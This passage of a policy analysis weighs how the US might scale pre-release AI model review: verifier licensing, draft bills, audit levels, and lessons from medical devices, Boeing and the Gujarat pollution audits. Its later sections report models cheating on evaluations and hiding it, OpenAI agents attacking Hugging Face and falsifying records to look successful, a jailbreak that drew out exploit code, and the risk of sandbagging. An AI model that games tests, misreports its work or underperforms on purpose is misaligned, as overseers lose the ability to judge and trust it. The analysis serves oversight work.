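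Licensed verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed, except in cases of wilful misconduct. This immunity should attract more organisations, because few could insure themselves against a billion-dollar claim. It would also remove one of the main reasons for a careless verifier to improve.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it on October 16, 2026. Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check developers' models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Developers could pay the evaluators but could not tie the fee to the findings. As under the FRONTIER Act, an evaluator that saw an imminent risk would have 72 hours to alert the department. But Commerce would then have to persuade a federal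 court before it could block the model.

The evaluators would not need a licence. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that they could certify themselves and that Commerce could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". An evaluator that found serious problems might lose its client to a less thorough competitor.

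In a June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) itself warned of companies shopping for the most generous evaluator and wrote that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist." It suggested exploring licences for evaluators, paying them from a common fund, rating them on the rigour of their reasoning, and assigning the best ones to developers at random. The framework addresses this danger much better than the bill does.

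Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft did not include everything the company would like in law. According to *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he also said a revision would make clear that states keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators. Mowshowitz remained critical, partly because an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. If that evaluator missed a danger, Commerce would have little evidence to take to court.

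There is a reasonable case for starting without licences. Officials don't yet know what a good AI review looks like, and strict rules written too early could exclude capable newcomers. Licensing could also take a long time, as it did for European medical devices. But if a draft never lets Commerce set standards, Commerce can't tighten the rules once it knows more.

### Federally funded research centres

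The Federation of American Scientists proposes delegating reviews to research centres that the US government already funds. The Defense Department would choose several to assess models under Executive Order 14409. Candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. These centres have secure facilities and technical staff, and already work with the agencies that the order put in charge of benchmarking. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

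These centres don't depend on developers for money, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. They could also run classified tests. But they get most of their income from federal agencies, so they may be less willing than a private evaluator to contradict the NSA. Congress also limits how many staff years the Defense Department can buy from such centres. Unless it raised the limit, AI reviews would compete with other defence research for staff time.

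The plan covers only the order's cyber tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a new research centre for the Commerce Department that could evaluate AI models more generally. The centre could compete with the AI industry for staff, which would address the low pay that makes hiring hard for CAISI, but both would still recruit from the same small pool of people.

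### The evaluators available today

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of the private evaluators. They define an audit as a rigorous outside check of a developer's safety claims and practices, with deep access to non-public information. They concluded that frontier AI auditing did not yet exist by that standard at the end of 2025. Several of them work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which carry out evaluations, so they know the field well but would probably also gain from a law requiring audits.

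Most evaluators had only the access that ordinary users have. Developers took part voluntarily, usually under confidential contracts, and sometimes didn't name their evaluators. Evaluators mostly tested models once and paid much less attention to how developers made decisions or protected their systems. They relied on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which show how far readers can rely on an audit. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

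| Level | Time needed | Rough cost | What the audit could still miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Abilities that are hard to draw out, and any deliberate concealment |
| 2. Moderate | Several months | $1 million or more | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years, with continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
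| 4. Very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

They recommended level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They judged levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. A few assessments had already reached level 1, including METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk that its models might sabotage work.

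A quick level 1 audit could fit within the 30 days of Executive Order 14409, but a level 2 audit could not. But longer audits can catch problems that a test of one model misses. A company may be using a riskier model internally, or may loosen a filter after the auditors leave. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine whole companies and to keep checking between audits. Those audits would complement pre-deployment evaluations rather than replace them.

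### New capacity or the same few specialists

Evaluators would need only 20 to 40 full-time specialists to give each year's 30 or so American flagship models a level 1 audit. At the earlier estimate of $454,000 a year for each technical post, a person-week costs about $10,000, so the fee for a level 1 audit would pay for roughly 30 to 60 person-weeks, and the $1 million fee for a level 2 audit would pay for about 100. At $450,000 each, the 30 level 1 audits would cost $13.5 million, slightly less than CAISI had for fiscal 2026.

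Developers could easily afford that. Private evaluators can pay more than the government does, and they can hire foreign citizens for unclassified work. If they attracted people who would otherwise have built models, delegation would add review capacity.

Gillian Hadfield, who helped develop the idea of licensed verifiers, argues in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026) that giving CAISI more money to run tests isn't enough, because nobody yet knows how to tell when a model has had enough testing. The best independent work comes from a few small groups, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which depend on whatever access they can negotiate. A licensed market would bring investment and talent into the science of testing. Her argument is plausible over five or ten years, but in the first year or two most of the demand would fall on the groups that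 already exist.

Brundage and colleagues also favor private auditors because no single institution would then control AI oversight. That became more important in September 2026, when AISI nearly lost access to new American models. A government would find it harder to shut out several independent evaluators than one.

Licensed evaluators could hire the people who are supposed to check them. Suppose CAISI has seven reviewers and repeats one review in five, which lets it oversee 54 reviews a year. If licensed evaluators hired three of the seven, CAISI would have 180 person-weeks left and could oversee only 27 reviews a year, even though more people in the country would be reviewing models.

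A shortage of specialists could also limit the number of reviews, however many firms are licensed. Both the FRONTIER Act and Brundage and colleagues would let a lead auditor subcontract parts of a review. Five firms might all hire the same biosecurity group, just as CAISI and the EU AI Office both already use SecureBio. If every review needed four weeks of a biosecurity specialist's time, and only three specialists were available for 45 weeks each a year, they could support 33 reviews a year (3 × 45 ÷ 4).

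Having few clients may also undermine a verifier's independence. Accounting rules often treat an auditor's independence as doubtful if one client provides more than 10 or 15 percent of its fees. If all clients pay the same amount, a firm needs at least seven to stay under 15 percent and at least eleven to stay under 10 percent. If only six developers had to hire a verifier, even a firm that served all six couldn't meet either limit from that work alone. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that firms could earn the rest of their income from other clients.

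### Medical devices in the United States

Since the late 1990s, the FDA has let accredited firms review some medical devices, but only those of low or moderate risk. A manufacturer can pay a firm to assess whether its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The firm sends its recommendation to the FDA, which aims to make the final decision within 30 days.

FDA staff often repeated the private firms' reviews, which gave manufacturers little reason to pay for them. By 2017 this was enough of a problem that the agency promised, in its fee agreement with the device industry, to draw up a plan for eliminating routine re-review. If CAISI repeated every review, it would be in the bottom row of the table above, where delegation leaves it worse off.

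The FDA's attempt to delegate factory inspections had even less effect at first. GAO found that accredited organisations carried out only two independent inspections between March 2004 and October 2006. Manufacturers had to volunteer and pay for the inspections, and many were unsure of the consequences. A voluntary scheme for AI could similarly have plenty of licensed evaluators but few developers willing to use them.

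### Europe's notified bodies

The European Union delegates much more. Private organisations called notified bodies decide whether most medium- and high-risk medical devices can go on sale, and national authorities supervise these organisations.

This system failed in the case of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company that filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified the company's quality system and visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, but it announced the visits in advance. The scandal contributed to a stricter law in 2017, which applied to most devices from May 2021.

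Under the new law, notified bodies had to apply for designation again, and manufacturers needed new certificates even for devices that had been on sale for years. The EU therefore had fewer notified bodies just as their workload rose. By the start of 2023, it had designated 36 under the new rules.

The European Commission published figures on the backlog in January 2023, when it proposed extending the deadlines. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. The notified bodies expected to have issued about 7,000 certificates by May 2024. But about 21,400 old certificates were due to expire between January 2023 and May 2024, so the new ones would have replaced only about a third.

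At the expected pace of roughly 260 certificates a month, the 6,130 outstanding applications would have taken about two years to process, and many manufacturers hadn't applied yet. In March 2023 the EU moved the May 2024 deadline to the end of 2027 for most of the highest-risk devices and the end of 2028 for the others. It did so mainly to keep hospitals from losing devices they relied on.

AI developers could have similar trouble getting models reviewed if Congress made verification compulsory before enough verifiers had licences. The medical-device extension let manufacturers keep selling products that had passed the older checks. A new AI model would have no older certificate, so an extension would mean releasing it without verification.

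### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration delegated much of its review of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees. One of the aircraft crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after receiving faulty data from a sensor.

According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing by November 2016. An FAA office of about 45 people supervised roughly 1,500 Boeing employees who worked on the agency's behalf, about 33 each. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS, the plane's new flight-control software, could move the horizontal tail in one activation from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. Key FAA officials did not learn of the change or understand what it meant.

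The House Transportation Committee's 2020 investigation found conflicts of interest and poor communication. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39 percent of respondents who did FAA work said they had perceived undue pressure. Congress responded in December 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve these employees individually and forbidding companies to interfere with their work.

Brundage and colleagues cite the crashes as a warning against self-certification. The case is weaker evidence against independent verifiers, who wouldn't be on the developer's payroll. But the failure to pass on information about the change to MCAS could easily recur in AI. After a verifier approved a model, the developer might give it a new tool without explaining how much more the model could do with it. Officials who had handed over most of the technical work might not know what to ask.

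### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The usual objection to private auditors is that they won't criticise the companies that pay them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this in a two-year experiment in Gujarat, separate from the one on random inspections.

Gujarat required many industrial plants to hire private auditors, who measured their pollution and reported to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, often too little to cover the cost of measuring properly. Both the low pay and the plant's control over hiring gave auditors a reason to invent acceptable figures.

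The researchers took 473 plants and randomly chose 233 for a new system. The other 240 carried on as before. The new system changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not choose a lenient one.
2. Auditors got a fixed fee from a central pool. It was high enough to cover proper measurement and a modest profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated some of the measurements at about 20 percent of the audited plants. Auditors did not know in advance which ones.
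4. In the second year, auditors whose figures were closer to the repeat measurements earned more.

The researchers also had independent engineers measure pollution at plants under the old system to check how honest the ordinary audits were. Auditors reported that only 7 percent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but the independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell suspiciously just below the limit.

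Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly when the central pool paid them, which is strong evidence that the system mattered more than the auditors' character or skill.

The plants' emissions also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system. (A standard deviation measures how much plants differ from one another.) The overall fall was modest, but it came mostly from the heaviest polluters. The regulator could close plants, so an honest report gave their owners a reason to clean up.

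### Applying the Gujarat system to AI

The experiment supports the objection that auditors have a conflict of interest when the companies they audit choose and pay them. It also shows that a government can greatly reduce the problem without replacing the auditors. Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would let developers choose their evaluators. Forbidding payments that depend on the result doesn't remove the conflict, because an evaluator may still soften its findings to get hired again.

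A central pool to pay for AI audits would be affordable. Thirty level 1 audits a year would cost about $13.5 million, and repeating one in five would add $2.7 million, for a total of $16.2 million. Large developers already pay a fee under the FRONTIER Act, but it covers only the cost of the Act's registration scheme, so Congress would have to extend the fee to fund the pool.

The researchers in Gujarat introduced the changes together, so nobody knows how much each one contributed. A government that adopted only random assignment might get much less than the 80 percent reduction.

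Random assignment also works best when many auditors can do the same job. If three licensed evaluators served six developers, only one might have the biologists that a particular review needed, so that review could not be assigned at random. Evaluators might also want other benefits from developers, such as free computing power, access for their own research, or future jobs. A central pool would stop evaluators from depending on developers for audit fees but not for these other benefits, so the government would also need rules on disclosure and on moving between jobs at evaluators and developers.

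Repeat checks deter less when there are few reports. With a 20 percent check rate, a Gujarat auditor who falsified the results for five plants had about a 67 percent chance of being checked by the engineers on at least one of them (1 − 0.8^5). An AI evaluator who softened one report a year would face only a 20 percent chance at the same rate. But with 12 reports a year in total, CAISI could repeat a larger share. Repeating half, at 20 person-weeks each, would take 120 of its 315 person-weeks.

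The checks are also harder to interpret. An engineer can repeat a chimney measurement with the same instrument and compare the result with a legal limit. But two honest AI evaluators can get very different results because they used different software or token budgets, or scored cheating differently. The scoring of cheating greatly changed the results of METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. CAISI would have to specify a test closely enough for a second team to reproduce it before it could penalise an evaluator for a wrong answer.

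## Whether throughput is the limit that matters most

If CAISI's staff doubled tomorrow, it would review more models, but the number of dangerous ones released might fall only a little. A review prevents harm only if it finds the danger and someone then changes the release. Roughly:

share of dangerous models stopped = share reviewed × chance that a review finds the danger × chance that the finding changes the release

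Extra staff mainly increase the share of models that get reviewed. The chance of finding a danger also depends on testers' access to the models and on the validity of the tests. Whether a finding changes anything depends mostly on legal authority and the testers' independence.

In the earlier example, two teams get 15 models a year, and developers release any model that arrives when both teams are busy. The two teams review about 65 percent of the models, and four teams would review 93 percent. Suppose reviews find half of the dangers and half of those findings change the release. Doubling the number of teams then raises the share of dangerous models stopped from 16 to 23 percent. Even unlimited staff would raise it only to 25 percent, unless they also improved each review.

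### The June 2026 withdrawals

Faster testing doesn't give testers control over a release if they can't block it. In June 2026 the US government held up models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and there is no public evidence that a shortage of reviewers caused either delay.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 on June 9. In the preceding weeks, the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). On June 12, the government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer.

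Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who bypassed Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tried the same tasks on weaker models. Many found the same flaws, and every model it tested could reproduce the exploit code, including the small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that result, but the government gave no details of its concern in its letter.

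Officials restored access in stages. On June 26 they let Anthropic return Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). On June 30 they lifted the controls on Fable 5, and customers got it back the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). A licensing official would describe the decision the same way, although an executive order four weeks earlier had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

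Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked it to limit access to government-approved partners, the first request of its kind according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). About 20 companies got the preview on June 26, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The public release was delayed until July 9.

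CAISI ran tests during both delays. The government cleared GPT-5.6 after CAISI ran additional tests and officials met with OpenAI, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive described a "collaborative back and forth" with the Commerce and Treasury secretaries and said the company made many changes during the talks (Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026)).

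For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stops Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, CAISI's results gave little support for withdrawing the model. According to the June 30 letter, the decision to lift the controls was based on Anthropic's commitments, such as reporting security risks and working with the government on future releases. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

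Officials restricted Fable 5 without waiting for a review of the Amazon report, and they lifted the restrictions after negotiating with the company. A larger CAISI might have finished its tests a few days sooner, but that would have changed little unless officials had been willing to wait for the results.

The episode also shows that the government can stop a release when it wants to. It had no agreed standard for deciding when a test result was bad enough. Anthropic says it supports a legal power to block unsafe models, but warned that pulling a model over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if officials applied the same standard to everyone. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale that scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

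1. How far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models.
2. How many different kinds of attack it helps with.
3. How much effort it takes to turn into a real attack.
4. How easily other people could find or obtain it.

Amazon's technique would presumably score low on the first criterion if Haiku 4.5 can produce the same code. A CAISI team with time to spare could check such a claim in a few days, so a standard like this would make extra reviewers more useful.

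### METR's inquiry at OpenAI

Government testers with more staff still can't examine what a developer doesn't show them. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, METR did the only outside investigation. California's frontier AI law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but according to Goyal and colleagues, it defines them so narrowly that this attack didn't count. METR therefore depended on OpenAI's invitation to investigate.

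METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven agreed questions. They could not look into how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says any important removals are marked in the text. The team also couldn't run the main model involved in the attack, which OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from using too.

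The importance of OpenAI's limits on data became clear as it gradually relaxed them. OpenAI had originally planned a two-day visit, and for the first two visits it provided about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the attack. When METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied a broader set of 1,196. On the third visit, the investigators learned that they had misunderstood "PHASEONE", a term that appeared throughout the agents' messages. They had thought it was a stage of a project, but it was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the work. Three more investigators reading the original 285 transcripts might easily have made the same mistake.

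Once the data arrived, capacity became a serious problem. The team reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Even if each were only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, reading them all at 250 words a minute would take one person 65,000 hours, or about 36 years of full-time work. Doubling the team from three to six would hardly have helped, so METR gave most of the analysis to AI agents and used about $400,000 of free computing credits. By IFP's percentages, that is about 40 percent of what CAISI could spend on compute in a year with a $15 million budget.

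The agents doing the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They made errors that METR didn't notice for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. METR found no sign that the analysis agents had lied, but could not rule it out.

METR also wrote that while drafting its report, it was aware the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. It stands by its conclusions, but an investigator with a legal right of entry wouldn't have to consider that risk.

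Developers may be starting to offer government testers better access. After the June withdrawals, Anthropic promised to give the US government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with technical staff and a "significant compute allocation". CAISI would need reviewers to use these resources, so better access could make its staff shortage a more important limit.

### Cheating and test awareness

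In July 2026 AISI reported that every model it had checked for cheating in its cyber evaluations had attempted it. AISI defines cheating as taking a shortcut to a result by breaking a task's rules or going outside its scope. The share of runs with an attempt ranged from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The true rates may be higher, because AISI found the attempts with an AI monitor that probably missed some.

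Asking the models doesn't solve the problem. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time when asked about it, and that their written reasoning often didn't mention it. AISI therefore reviews transcripts by hand before publishing results, and believes that cheating has not inflated any of its published scores. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, however, METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment. METR therefore could not give a robust time horizon for the model.

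Models can also recognise that they are being tested and guess how they will be graded. The agents in the OpenAI incident had read a paper describing their benchmark, and inferred that a grader would check their transcripts for forbidden shortcuts. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not built that check. The agents worked hard to make their results look legitimate, and falsified records, always on a small scale, in about 7 percent of the transcripts. They were trying to look more successful than they were, but a model with the same understanding of a test could try to look less capable, which would be worse for a government deciding whether to allow its release.

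Running a misleading test more often adds little. Suppose cheating inflates a model's measured success rate by 10 percentage points, and the measured rate is about 30 percent. The typical error combines this bias with random variation:

typical error = √(bias² + p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Doubling the number of runs from 100 to 200 would reduce the typical error from 11.0 points to 10.5. Halving the bias while keeping 100 runs would reduce it to 6.8 points.

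Extra runs can do harm when the tasks are faulty. METR cites an estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the targets in OpenAI's benchmark were impossible to break into in the intended way. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks, so more runs would have led more agents to look for ways to cheat.

However, testers fix many of these problems by spending staff time reading transcripts, repairing broken tasks and checking what the monitors flag. AISI says this work slows its results, and that pressure to move quickly may leave evaluators too little time for it. If CAISI doubled its staff but kept the number of reviews the same, it could make each result more trustworthy. Staff time would help less with a model that deliberately hides an ability, because the transcripts may show no sign of it.

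### CAISI's independence and the unpublished framework

Findings can also fail to influence a release because officials ignore or suppress them. CAISI has an acting director, who also runs its parent institute. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials cited by ABC News. Critics fear this could lead to altered or muted findings, though there is no public evidence that anyone has altered one. In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its assessments.

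The public now sees CAISI's findings mainly when they concern models from foreign competitors. In July AISI published a joint assessment with CAISI that found Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading American models on cyber tasks. There may be good reasons to treat American models differently, since CAISI tests many of them before release and under agreements that protect trade secrets.

The administration completed the testing framework in August, but it was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News. It remained so on October 13, when Conner listed open questions about it. One question, which matters a great deal to AISI, was whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

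The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that this secrecy invites abuse. For example, officials could give one political party's national committee early access to a model before an election and deny it to the other's. They could also hold back one company's model while clearing a competitor's. The think tank doesn't claim that either has happened. It proposes mandatory disclosure, court review and a possible override by Congress, none of which would need more testers.

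Some observers think moving CAISI closer to the president could bring it more prominence and money. The move would be reasonable if CAISI could still publish unwelcome results. If it couldn't, doubling its staff would mostly produce more reports that outsiders never see. Private reports can still help developers fix flaws, but they don't help customers or Congress judge whether the developers did so.

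### When more reviewers would help most

Extra reviewers matter more when more models need review. The table applies the formula from the start of this section to two teams, first with 15 models a year and then with 70, the middle arrival rate. Each percentage is the share of dangerous models stopped. As before, each review takes six weeks, and a model ships unreviewed if both teams are busy.

| Change | 15 models a year | 70 models a year |
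| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16% | 5% |
| Twice as many review teams | 23% | 11% |
| Reviews find 75% of dangers instead of 50% | 24% | 8% |
| 75% of findings change the release instead of 50% | 24% | 8% |
| All three | 52% | 24% |

With 15 models, better tests or stronger authority would help about as much as doubling the staff. With 70, doubling the staff would help the most, because the two teams would otherwise review only 22 percent of the models. Different assumptions would change the percentages but not the pattern. A body gains more from extra staff when it reviews a smaller share of the models, provided somebody acts on the findings. If no finding ever changed a release, every figure in the table would be zero.

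A low threshold for review could therefore make throughput the main limit. So could a review deadline like OpenAI's, since a developer could release its model if CAISI didn't finish in time.

Mandatory approval would make capacity matter even more. If every model needed a finished review before release, two teams could clear at most 17 of the 70 models a year, and officials would soon be under pressure to shorten the reviews or raise the threshold. A government that required approval would therefore need to hire many more testers, preferably before the law took effect.

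CAISI's reviews are voluntary today, and it can't block a release. With $15 million a year, it could give each American flagship model a fairly thorough review. For pre-release testing of those models, its limited authority and independence are probably bigger constraints than throughput. Throughput already matters more if CAISI also has to cover Chinese models, variants and updates.

### The cost of a slow gate

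Delays can also do harm, because security teams use the same models to find and fix flaws. During the June withdrawals, several cybersecurity leaders signed a letter urging the government to restore access, according to eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts*.

Defenders have a limited time to benefit from the best closed models before attackers can get similar ones without safeguards. In July 2026 AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A 30-day review would use up 14 to 25 percent of a four-to-seven-month lead. The 18-week average wait in the two-team example would use up at least 59 percent of it, and possibly all, before the review started.

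Giving selected organisations early access reduces this problem. Mythos 5 returned to a group of American organisations several days before Fable 5 returned to the public, and GPT-5.6 went to about 20 companies first. But a hospital or a volunteer software project outside the chosen group still has to wait, and the chosen companies get a head start on their competitors.

Slow pre-release review also favours large developers. Anthropic can promise the government dedicated staff and computing power, which a start-up with 20 employees can't match. A level 1 audit costing $450,000 would take 4.5 percent of a year's revenue at a company that brings in $10 million, but less than 0.005 percent at one that brings in $10 billion. A company with one product may also earn nothing while it waits for review, whereas a large developer can keep selling its older models.

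A high threshold would spare most small developers from review, since few of them train models at the frontier. A small company whose model did reach the threshold would still have to wait, and a larger review staff could help it more than any of the other reforms by shortening that wait.
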